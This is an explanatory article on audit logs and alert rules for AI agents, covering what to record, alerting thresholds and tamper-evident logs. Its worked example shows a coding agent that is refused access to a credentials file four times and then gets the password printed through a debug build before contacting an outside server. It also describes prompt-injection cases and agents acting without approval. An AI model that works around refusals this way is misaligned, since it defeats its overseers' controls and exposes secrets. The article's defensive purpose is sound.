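# Audit logs and security alerts for AI agents: how much to record and when to alert a person

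## How an agent's action becomes a log entry and an alert

An audit log is a lasting, ordered record of what happened in a computer system. People use it to find out what someone or something did, and on whose authority. Companies that run AI agents write these logs automatically and set rules that alert a person when the logged actions look dangerous. Both practices come from ordinary computer security, but agents complicate them because one instruction from a person can lead to hundreds of actions that nobody chose individually.

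An agent here means a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools, such as a shell (a program that executes typed commands), a web browser or a payment system. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, reads the model's request for a tool, checks whether the request is allowed, runs the tool, and adds the result to the model's next input. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses "harness" for all code that runs between model calls. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses a stricter definition with four required parts: the loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters the model's context, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. Under either definition, the agent's tool calls pass through the harness, so it is the obvious place to write the log.

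A harness can restrain an agent through permissions and a sandbox. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take without asking, and the sandbox limits what its processes can reach at all. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the two fail independently, which matters in the example below.

### Why a log of errors is not enough

A log that records only errors can miss the worst things an agent does. Microsoft describes an email agent that asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent reads a page containing hidden instructions and passes them back to the email agent, which then forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. All of this happens without a failed call or an abnormal health metric.

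Logging successful actions as well helps, but an auditor may still lack information they need. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email, with both actions in the log. The log might omit that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent retried with different wording, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor then cannot tell whether the first email passed the check or a retry got round the policy. The paper also proves formally that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. For example, an auditor cannot check the rule "This tool requires prior approval" against a log that doesn't record approvals.

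Agent logs often omit approvals and permissions. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which researchers replayed existing agent runs through a rule monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems usually keep inputs, outputs and running costs, but fewer keep the permissions behind an action. They explain that software can copy operational details straight from a running call, while someone has to attach the permission deliberately.

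Logs that omit the authority behind an action also help attackers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to contracts and payments. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits that access and uses it to approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because every action appears under the trusted agent's identity.

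### A build repair, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build (the automated process that turns source code into a working program). The build fails because it cannot log in to a package server, so the agent looks for credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar real incident, in which an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens.

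The operator in the example has one alert rule, which sends a high-severity alert after three refusals within two minutes. The rule then enters a 300-second cooldown, during which it sends no more alerts.

| Time | Agent's action | Harness's decision | Alert rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | Opens the credentials file | Refuses | First match, no alert |
| 14:02:31 | Opens it by its full path | Refuses | Second match, no alert |
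| 14:03:02 | Prints it with a shell command | Refuses | Third match, alert |
| 14:03:48 | Copies it into the project folder | Refuses | Match, but cooldown is running |
| 14:05:20 | Runs the build script with debug output, which prints the password | Allows | No match |
| 14:06:10 | Opens a connection to an unfamiliar outside server | Allows | No match |

Each row is an event, one thing that happened and that the harness can record. The table omits the most important thing that happened in this run, which is that the build script read the credentials file at 14:05:20. The permission rule covered only the agent's own attempts to access the file, and the sandbox let the script read it, so the harness recorded only that the agent ran a script. A logger at the operating-system boundary would have recorded the file read. Wang and colleagues point out that records from outside the harness carry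 less information about the task they belong to, and few systems combine them with the harness's own records. Logs can also miss whole agents. ASH's *Security and Guardrails*, the documentation of a small independent agent project, states that the project's logging script does not run for sub-agents launched through external wrappers. One such sub-agent had earlier edited a production file without approval.

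Next the harness writes the log entry. harombe's *Audit Logging* describes how the software project automatically sends tool calls and security decisions to a database, removing credentials on the way. On ASH's system, though, a tool call goes ahead unrecorded if the disk is full or another process has locked the log file. ASH accepts this because otherwise a full disk would halt all overnight work until a person stepped in.

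An entry can also contain too little detail. The verbosity level sets how much the log records about each event. If it kept only the name of the 14:05:20 command, an investigator couldn't tell from the entry that the command's output contained a password. Recording the output would put the password in the log too, unless the redaction software recognised it.

Verbosity is separate from severity, the label for how serious an event or alert is. A refused attempt to access a credentials file can deserve high severity even if its entry is one line long, while the full transcript of a harmless test may run to megabytes at the lowest severity. Ordinary logging software makes the two easy to confuse because it often has one scale running from "debug" to "error", and an operator who sets it to "error" discards everything milder. That setting could leave this run's log empty, because the harness refused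 four calls and allowed two as its configuration required, and none of that is a malfunction.

The rule check comes next. harombe's *Task 5.5.2* (2026) describes a working rule engine that compares the event's fields with the rule's conditions, counts the matches within the time window, and then checks the cooldown before it creates an alert and sends notifications. One of harombe's built-in rules needs five authentication failures within an hour, so these four refusals would not have triggered it, though another of its rules, for denied high-risk operations, might have fired at once.

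The two most dangerous events match no rule in the example. Builds routinely open outside connections, and this one is alarming only because of the events before it. A sequence rule, which requires certain events in order, could detect this pattern. The rules in harombe's documentation test an event's fields and count matches, and those in Sematext's *Alert Rules*, the manual for a commercial monitoring product, each apply to one event type. Neither kind can express "refusals, then an outside connection". Sematext also has a default rule based on a session's total risk score, which might catch the accumulated risk. Its default rule for connections to untrusted hosts is off until a customer enables it.

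The cooldown check suppresses the alert for the fourth refusal, so the person on duty does not learn that the agent kept trying. This does little harm here, but it would do far more if the same rule also covered outside connections, because the connection at 14:06:10 falls within the 300-second cooldown.

Either way, the log still contains every refusal, because logging and alerting are separate operations. Rampart's *Wazuh Integration* describes a setup in which Rampart checks an agent's tool calls against a policy and writes each decision to a file. Wazuh, a different security product, reads the file and applies its own alert rules. An operator could silence Wazuh entirely, and Rampart would still record every decision. Blocking is also separate from alerting. In Sematext's product, turning off notifications does not turn off the restrictions that stop an agent.

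An alert that passes these checks can still fail to reach anyone. ASH had to make its script wait for outgoing messages, because an alert is lost if the script exits before sending it. Settings can also stop alerts. Sematext sends nothing if a rule has no recipient, and customers can restrict notifications to certain hours. harombe's link to PagerDuty, a service that contacts staff on duty, has a minimum severity, so an alert labeled too low may never be sent that way.

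Triage is the first look at an alert, when a person decides whether to close it, keep it for later or investigate. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* warns that people who get too many pages (notifications meant to interrupt them at once) start to skim or ignore them, including real ones. Even an attentive person could misjudge the alert from 14:03:02, because it reports three refused reads by an agent with a login problem, which looks like a configuration fault. The evidence against that explanation came two and three minutes later and appears only in the log. To find it, the person has to open the trace, which contains all the events of that run under one shared identifier.

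The last step is to respond by stopping the agent, canceling the exposed password and finding out what went over the connection. The alert came three minutes and eight seconds before the connection, so anyone who took ten minutes to look at it would have been too late to keep the data from leaving. Delays can be much longer. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Software can react sooner. In Anthropic's auto mode, a session stops and goes to a person after three refused calls in a row or 20 in total. That limit would have stopped the build repair at 14:03:02 if the agent made no permitted calls between the refused ones.

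### Measuring how often alerts are right

To find out whether an alert rule is any good, someone has to apply it to many runs, not just one, establish which runs were harmful, and count how often the rule was right. The figures below are invented.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the rule flags, which is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, which is 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that concern a real problem, which is 16 of 65, or about 25%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first two rates even though about three in four alerts sent to the person on duty are false alarms.

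Anthropic published error rates for auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) judges proposed actions before they run. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the false-positive rate was 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, the classifier missed 17%, a true-positive rate of 83%. That sample is so small that one more miss would move the rate by about two points. These figures aren't enough to calculate precision (the share of alerts that are correct), which also depends on how common dangerous actions are in ordinary use. When they are rare, most alerts can be false even at a low false-positive rate. A rate of 0.4% per call also adds up over a run, so a run with 100 such calls would have roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false block, if the errors were independent.

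### Where practitioners disagree

The oldest dispute is over how much to record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want comprehensive logs that cover an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, but concede that these logs are bulky, often repetitive and hard to extract anything from. Srikumar and Nguyen think that a bank which logged every reasoning step and tool call would face impractical costs, and they would reserve heavy monitoring for high-stakes uses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is itself a valuable target for attackers because it may contain personal data and details of access tokens.

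People also differ over how readily to alert, and the build repair shows the drawbacks of both extremes. A rule that fired on a single refusal would have alerted someone 57 seconds sooner, but it would also have interrupted them whenever any agent tried to access a locked file. An alert that required refusals followed by an outside connection would have been far more convincing, but it would not have fired until 14:06:10, when the connection was already open.

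The newest dispute is over whether a person or a program should review an agent's action first. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a system in which a program does the first review. When a pending action triggers a rule, a second model examines the agent's recent records and its assigned task before the action runs, and returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. If the system flags the agent, it blocks the action, shuts the agent down and keeps the cited records as an incident report. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that in internal evaluations, the company's classifier caught more dangerous actions than developers did when they clicked through permission prompts, which offers some support for having a program look first. The government agencies still want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance,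 and Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

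## The case for recording every decision in full

If an operator kept the audit log small by recording only the actions the harness refused, the log of the build repair would omit the script that printed the password and the connection to an outside server, because the harness allowed both.

Supporters of full recording want an entry for every decision the harness makes, including routine ones. Harm can come from a series of steps that the rules permit individually, so nobody knows beforehand which event will matter, and unrecorded events are usually lost.

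*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reviewed ten families of security mechanisms and found none that limits how much information an agent may combine over a whole task. For example, an agent allowed to read a company's travel bookings and its calendar could combine them to uncover a planned merger that neither reveals alone. A check that looks at one call at a time would approve both. According to the review, only a later audit can detect such a violation. The auditor would need records of calls that looked harmless when they ran.

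### What an auditor has to establish

Nian and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. They say nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit, and they define "enough" by what an auditor must establish. The auditor has to determine what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether the action complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. A log can lack any one of these while containing the other four. For example, it might record a database call without the query, or show that one agent called an outside service but omit that another agent had assigned the task.

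They also argue that most of this evidence has to be produced while the agent runs. An inspector can read the code before deployment but can't see what the agent will do with it, and an investigator afterwards has only the evidence that survived. To find out how much can survive without logs, they hid a statistical signal in the text each agent wrote, so that someone with the key could later work out which agent wrote which passage. With all the agents' names removed from the output, the method's attribution score was between 21% and 24%, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. Scores this low make the method a poor substitute for a log. The signal also has to be in the text from the start, and it can't establish whether anyone broke a policy.

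Nian and colleagues argue that a system that blocks dangerous actions still needs records to explain the actions it blocks and trace the ones it allows. They say the same software can do both jobs, and their example is Aegis, a firewall that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the decision. Aegis adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, a small delay compared with the seconds a model takes to respond.

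Their evidence that existing agents lack adequate records is weaker. They scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, but 64% of these involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model, which is only indirect evidence about logging. They built all the tools used to produce their evidence, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system. They also give no guidance on how much of a run a log must cover to be good enough, which operators with limited storage budgets would most like to know.

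### The fields of a decision record

A complete decision record for the build script at 14:05:20 might look like this. The names and values are invented.

```json
{
  "event": 5,
  "trace": "build-repair-0412",
  "time": "14:05:20",
  "started_by": "j.ortiz",
  "agent": {"id": "coding-agent-2", "config": "v31"},
  "task": "Fix the failing build",
  "tool": "shell",
  "arguments": "./build.sh --debug",
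  "rule": "allow-project-scripts",
  "verdict": "allow",
  "approval": "not required",
  "result": {"exit_code": 1, "output": "stored separately, ref 5-out"},
  "earlier_events": [1, 2, 3, 4]
}
```

After the identifiers and the time, the first field in the record is the person who started the task, and many organisations could not fill it in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. Part of the cause is technical. Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, for instance, ties each call to the agent's service role and does not carry the identity of the person the agent works for.

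The record needs more than the agent's name to identify it, because the agent's tools and instructions can change between runs, or during a run if it can install new tools. The "config" value points to the version in use at that moment. If the agent had handed the job to a sub-agent, the record would also need the full chain of delegation back to the developer.

Recording the task lets an auditor check whether each action serves it. Running a build script clearly serves "Fix the failing build", but opening a connection to an unfamiliar server may not. The log has to record the tool and its arguments exactly, because in this example only the argument `--debug` distinguishes an ordinary build from one that prints a password.

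An investigator needs the rule as well as the verdict to tell a bad rule from a fault in the software that applied it. In this case, the operator's rule allowed any script in the project folder, so the harness worked as configured and the operator should change the rule.

The approval field contains "not required" rather than a blank, because a blank could mean either that the action needed no approval or that it needed approval and the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues regard telling these apart as an open problem, and suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of a run. Missing approval records can also cause false alarms. In the replay experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, gaps in the logs led the monitor to flag 29.3% of harmless runs.

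When a person approved the action, the record should name them and count how often the agent has used the approval. Shah and Kathrotia cite research showing that an agent which retries a step, or resumes after a crash, can execute a single approval several times. A signature makes the approval harder to deny later, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that it proves only that the holder of a key signed, not that the person understood what the agent would do.

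The result field is awkward because the output here contains the password. The example keeps the output in a separate store, which can have tighter access, and puts only a pointer in the log. The result also arrives after the decision, so software that never edits old entries must write a second entry for it. The example merges the two entries for readability.

The last field links the script to the four refusals before it. Those links make what would otherwise seem a routine build look like the fifth step in a search for credentials. Such links show the order of events but not their causes. The harness can record the text in the model's input when it chose the command, but not which parts of that text led to the choice.

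### Three views of one agent

A decision record covers the moment when the harness allows or refuses something. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package meant to cover the rest of an agent's activity, which the paper divides into three "surfaces". The operational surface consists of the calls the agent's own code makes, with their timing and results. The cognitive surface contains the prompts sent to the model, its replies, and any reasoning or plans it writes out. The contextual surface covers the agent's interactions with outside systems such as websites, databases and file stores.

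In the build repair, the operational surface would show the call that started the build script, and the cognitive surface might show why the model turned on debug output. The contextual surface would show the outside connection if the agent opened it through one of the Python libraries that the package monitors. If a separate program opened it, such as one the agent started from the shell, that monitoring would miss it.

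AgentTrace puts a wrapper around each public method of the agent's code. When something calls the method, the wrapper writes a "start" event with a summary of the arguments before running the original method. If the model's reply includes a marked section of reasoning, the wrapper saves that section as a cognitive event and passes on the answer without it. It then writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper writes an "error" event and passes the error on, so that the agent behaves as it would have without logging. Each event carries a timestamp, its surface and the identifier of the trace. Because the wrapper writes the start event first, an investigator can see that a call began even if the computer crashes halfway through it.

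AlSayyad and colleagues present a design but report no measurements of how well it works. The wrapper saves summaries of arguments and results, which may not preserve a detail like `--debug`. A failure in the logging code never stops the agent, so the agent can keep working without a record. The package can capture a model's stated reasons at length, but its format has no field for the permission or approval behind an action.

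AgentTrace illustrates the main conclusion of the November 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. If a fact is missing from the log, later analysis can only infer it. For example, Watson, one tool in the survey, reconstructs an agent's probable reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The survey classes the result as inference because the agent never recorded that reasoning. Converting logs from different systems to a common format doesn't solve the problem either, since two systems can use the same field to mean different things. This is a good argument against judging a log by its size, but it doesn't weaken the case for complete decision records, which are meant to hold the facts that the survey found missing.

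### Inside the harness or at its edges

Most of the logging systems that Wang and colleagues compared run inside the agent's software, as AgentTrace does. A smaller group intercepts activity from outside. AgentSight, for example, uses eBPF, a feature of the Linux operating system, to observe encrypted traffic to the model and the actions of programs without changing the agent. Other systems record traffic at a gateway, a server that agents must pass through to reach tools or outside services.

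Each position would produce a different record of the build repair:

| Where the logger sits | What it could record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The task, all six tool calls, the rules and the verdicts | The script's own reading of the credentials file |
| Network gateway | The outside connection and its destination | The refusals and everything the script did locally |
| Operating system | The script reading the file and the program that opened the connection | The task, the rules and the four refused calls, which never ran |

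An operator who relied on the operating system alone would thus lose the warning signs.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a similar problem with a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent tries to look up the salary and send the email. A checkpoint at the email service receives a valid login and an outside recipient, just as it would if the user had asked for the email. A checkpoint next to the agent's planning software can trace the attempt to the invitation, and can record both the rule that forbids the email and the untrusted text behind the attempt. But a sub-agent that calls the email service directly would bypass that checkpoint.

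The review concludes that operators need both. For logging, that means the inner and outer records should share an identifier, so that someone can later match the connection in one log to the task in the other.

### When the agent's memory changes

Even a complete log of tool calls doesn't record changes to the model's input. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness may replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Suppose the developer had begun the build repair by telling the agent not to contact outside servers, and the summary left that out. The log would show that the agent disobeyed by opening the connection, but not that the instruction had already disappeared from the model's input.

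Shah and Kathrotia argue that such losses are common. They cite a test in which compaction software kept, on average, 17% of users' constraints. Merging saved memories can also preserve a claim but drop the limits on its use, which happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and memory system that another group tested. A rollback can also be incomplete. In 25 of 63 cases, cached data from an abandoned attempt remained on the model's server and changed a later decision, even though the request no longer contained the text of that attempt.

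Their remedy is to write a record whenever the harness moves information. They list eight such transfers, including compaction, saving to memory, handing a task to a sub-agent and rolling back. A compaction record would hold the constraints in force, which of them the summary kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full transcript. Ordinary code can check whether a file name or an account number survived, but checking whether a paraphrased instruction survived takes another call to a model.

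In one of their examples, an agent reads a web page that contains a planted instruction. The page is so long that it triggers compaction, which drops one of the user's constraints. The agent then saves some of the page to memory. In a later session, it retrieves the saved text and takes a forbidden action. The harness then restores the files but not the state of the model's server. With transfer records, an auditor can trace the action through the saved memory to the web page, and can also see the dropped constraint and the incomplete rollback.

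Shah and Kathrotia tested the idea on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. A log of only the tool calls revealed 20 of the 120 faulty runs. A standard tracing format revealed 28, but wrongly flagged 42 of the harmless runs. The full transfer records revealed 118 with no false alarms, and led back to the exact step that caused the fault in the same share of cases, 98%. When the researchers removed the fields that link each piece of information to its source, that share fell to 48%.

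The result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose both the faults and the log format, and the six kinds of fault closely match the transfers that the format records. It does show that a log of tool calls can miss most failures of this kind. The test did not measure how often these failures occur in ordinary use.

### Making tampering visible

A log is poor evidence if the agent can edit it. An agent with shell access can delete lines from a log file in its own folder, and so can an intruder who has taken control of the agent. The usual first safeguard is for the harness to send each entry to storage that the agent can't reach and that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends this for agents' audit trails, using a storage mode that blocks changes until a retention period ends.

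The next step is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry stores the previous entry's hash, and its own hash covers both that value and the entry's content. Suppose a log has three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of previous entry | Own hash |
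|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:02, prints credentials file, refused | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:05:20, runs build script with debug output, allowed | 7c1e | b92d |
| 3 | 14:06:10, opens outside connection, allowed | b92d | 41fa |

If an intruder removes those words from entry 2 to hide the debug output, the entry's hash changes, say to 5d08. Entry 3 still stores the original hash, b92d, so anyone who recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would also create a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7c1e.

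The intruder can get round this by changing entry 3 to store 5d08 and computing a new hash for it, say 9e73, which makes the chain consistent again. Digital signatures make such changes detectable. The harness signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The intruder can still recompute hashes but can't sign the altered entries without the secret key.

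Even with signatures, the intruder can cut off the end of the log, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid signed chain without entry 3. To guard against this, the operator regularly publishes the latest hash or sends it to someone outside the company, which engineers call anchoring. If the operator sent out 41fa at 14:07, an auditor can see that a log ending in b92d is too short. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system called Agent Flight Recorder that groups events into batches and can publish one hash per batch on a public ledger. On synthetic data, it detected edits, deletions and reordering. An intruder can still remove entries added since the last hash was sent out without being detected.

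These protections remain rare. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident records in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

A chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. The three-entry chain is valid even though it omits the build script's reading of the credentials file, and a chain would not have revealed ASH's unlogged sub-agents either. Numbering can help a little, because if the harness numbers each call before trying to write the entry, a failed write leaves a visible gap. But an action that bypasses the harness leaves no gap because it is never numbered.

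A chain also preserves false entries as well as true ones. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line of text fooled a simple check on where information came from in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by matching each tool result to a call the harness had issued, instead of relying on labels inside the text. Shah and Kathrotia's own design assumes that the harness can be trusted and that the operator doesn't rewrite the store. They leave open how to handle actions taken through routes the harness doesn't log and attackers who flood the log with events.

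### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act will require logs from "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and some in regulated products. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

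The Act also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The words "under their control" matter for agents because when a company rents one, the vendor may hold most of the logs.

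Many agents will fall outside these rules. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a system used in one of the listed areas can still avoid being classed as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence a decision, unless it profiles people. A coding agent that repairs builds would probably not count as high-risk, while an agent that ranks job applicants probably would. The review also stresses that the Act requires outcomes such as traceability but leaves the technical design open. Article 12 doesn't mention policy verdicts or hash chains, so a company could comply with it and still lack much of the decision record described above.

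None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in an amending regulation of July 2026. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can limit the duty to build in logging for some regulated products where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so deployers of those products would still have to keep whatever logs the system generates.

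## The case for recording less, and how verbosity levels work

People who want smaller logs object to recording content, meaning the prompts people type, the files an agent reads and the output its tools return. They rarely object to an entry showing that the harness refused a call. In the build repair, a log with full content would include the package server's password, and anyone who could search the log could use that password.

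Logs can expose personal records as well as passwords. An agent that works for a personnel department reads salaries and sick notes, and a log of its tool output is a second copy of those records, often readable by people who don't have access to the originals. The log also exposes the employees who use the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attaches a developer's email address to the events it exports if the developer signed in with a Claude account, so an employer who includes prompt text in those events can read what each person asked. An intruder who gets into such a log can read material from many systems without breaking into any of them.

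### OpenAI's minimum list

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for companies that deploy agents, lists the least that an operator should collect:

- who or what started the work, the agent's identity and the task
- the relevant context and policy, with sensitive content minimised or redacted
- the tool action and its destination
- any approvals the action needed, and what the controls decided
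- the result and its material effect
- links to the company's other security records

OpenAI argues that useful evidence "does not require indiscriminate collection of content", and that operators should keep references and the details of each decision, and protect or leave out the rest. It concedes that prompts and context can help explain an action, but warns that they can also create privacy obligations and that data may leak when a company has other agents evaluate the evidence.

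Nearly every item on the list also appears in the decision record described in the previous section, so the two sides mostly disagree about whether to record content. But the list includes an action's "material effect", which an operator sometimes needs content to establish. For example, the failed build returned an exit code of 1, which doesn't show whether the password appeared in the output.

Solace sells a platform for running agents. According to the company's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the platform's audit log is on by default and never contains prompts, model responses or tool arguments. Solace wants the log to show who attempted what, when, and whether the software allowed it, without becoming as sensitive as the systems the agents use. The drawback is that a call that reads one customer's file produces much the same entry as a call that reads ten thousand.

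### Message levels

Software uses message levels to control which events it logs and content switches to control how much of each event it records.

Message levels come from syslog, a logging system that Eric Allman wrote in the 1980s for the Sendmail mail program. The current syslog standard, RFC 5424, numbers eight levels from 0 to 7: emergency, alert, critical, error, warning, notice, informational and debug. An operator picks a threshold, and the software drops every message less urgent than that.

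The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, uses the same eight names. The harness can request only messages at or above a chosen level from a tool's server. The protocol has no fixed default, so without a request, what gets sent depends on the server. The server also reports on its own work in these messages, and a compromised server could omit anything, so the messages can't replace the harness's log.

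Filtering an audit log by severity can remove the records of permitted access. Solace records refused access at "warning" and permitted access at "debug", and its audit records share one stream and one threshold with ordinary operational messages. An operator who sets the threshold at "informational" to reduce operational messages also loses every record of a rule allowing something, though a separate entry still shows that the tool ran. At "warning", the log also loses successful calls and keeps little besides refusals and failures.

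### Content switches and their defaults

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the format of logs, measurements and traces, and many agent products use it. Its conventions for generative AI define fields for the chat history, inputs and outputs. The vendor TrueFoundry reports that the current event carrying this content is opt-in, so software that follows the conventions leaves it out unless someone turns it on. An early version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any software that could capture prompts to let people turn this off, because users may type personal information into their prompts.

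OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* is still unfinished, with the status "Development". It says existing software should keep using its older version of the fields unless an operator chooses the newest, so two products can both follow OpenTelemetry and still record the same fact under different field names.

The defaults in the table come from Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code, Solace's current documentation, and the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for its coding agent Codex.

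| Software | Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY` | Export of events to the company's own systems | Off |
| Claude Code | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Text of prompts | Off, length only |
| Claude Code | `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | Text of the model's replies | Follows the prompt setting |
| Claude Code | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Commands, file paths and other arguments | Off |
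| Claude Code | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | Tool output, in traces | Off |
| Claude Code | `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Full requests to the model and its full responses | Off |
| Codex | `exporter` and `trace_exporter` | Export of events and traces | None |
| Codex | `log_user_prompt` | Text of prompts | Off |
| Codex | `persistence` | History on the developer's machine | Save all |
| Solace | `audit_log` | Decisions and tool runs, without content | On |

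A company that installs either coding agent with its default settings therefore gets no central log. If the company turns on only export, Claude Code leaves out both arguments and output. Codex leaves out the prompt, but OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists an "output snippet" among the fields of each tool result. In the build repair, Codex could therefore leave out the developer's harmless request and export the line with the password.

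OpenAI's example configuration for security teams also differs from its default by turning prompt logging on, because traditional security logs show that a process started or a file changed but not why.

The developer's computer can also hold content that the central log doesn't. By default, Codex saves its history there and Claude Code keeps session transcripts for 30 days. These files can help an investigator, but an agent with shell access might be able to alter them.

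### The build repair at three levels

The 14:05:20 event would look roughly like this in Claude Code's format, with invented values.

```text
Decisions only
  14:05:20  shell  accepted (source: config)  failed after 41 s  output 38 KB

Decisions with arguments
  adds: ./build.sh --debug

Full content
  adds: the 38 KB of output, the developer's request, the model's replies
```

Each level lets an investigator answer more questions about the whole run.

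| Question | Decisions only | With arguments | Full content |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the harness refuse calls? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did all four refusals concern the same file? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent turn on debug output? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which outside server did it contact? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the build print the password? | No | No | Yes, unless software redacted it |
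| What did the developer ask for? | No | No | Yes |
| Which files did the script open? | No | No | Only if the output names them |

If the log records only decisions, the two most dangerous events look like permitted shell commands. The burst rule from the first section would still work, because it only counts refusals. But nobody could write a rule for "refusals, then an outside connection", because the log wouldn't identify the connection. A low verbosity level limits future alerts as well as later investigations. It also falls short of OpenAI's minimum list, which includes the destination of each action.

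Logging the arguments would fill most of the gap and take little extra space, but arguments can contain secrets. If the agent had put the password into the command that opened the connection, the log would contain it. Anthropic advises companies to turn on tool details only if they have approved the system that receives them to hold such content.

Some facts are missing at every verbosity level. In a Claude Code event, "config" means that the software allowed or refused the tool call without asking anyone, but the event doesn't identify the rule or setting responsible. Even with full content, a trace may lack the output of a failed build, because Claude Code adds output only when a tool call returns successfully. The raw request bodies would probably include it, since the harness passes the output to the model in the next request.

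### How much storage 500 agents need

Srikumar and Nguyen objected to logging everything because of the cost. A rough estimate shows where the cost comes from. Suppose a company runs 500 agents, each agent completes four runs a day, and each run makes 100 tool calls, for a total of 200,000 calls a day. Suppose also that each call's decision and result entries take 2 KB together, its arguments add 2 KB and its output adds 10 KB.

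The raw request bodies grow much faster. A model has no memory between requests, so the harness sends the whole conversation each time. If each call adds 10 KB to the conversation, the first request after a call carries 10 KB of output, the second 20 KB and the hundredth 1,000 KB. Over one run that comes to

10 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10 KB × 5,050 = 50.5 MB,

although the run produced only 1 MB of new output. The calculation ignores compaction, which would reduce the total.

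| What the log keeps | Average per call | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 2 KB | 0.4 GB | 146 GB |
| Decisions with arguments | 4 KB | 0.8 GB | 292 GB |
| Full content, stored once | 14 KB | 2.8 GB | 1 TB |
| Raw request bodies | 505 KB | 101 GB | 37 TB |

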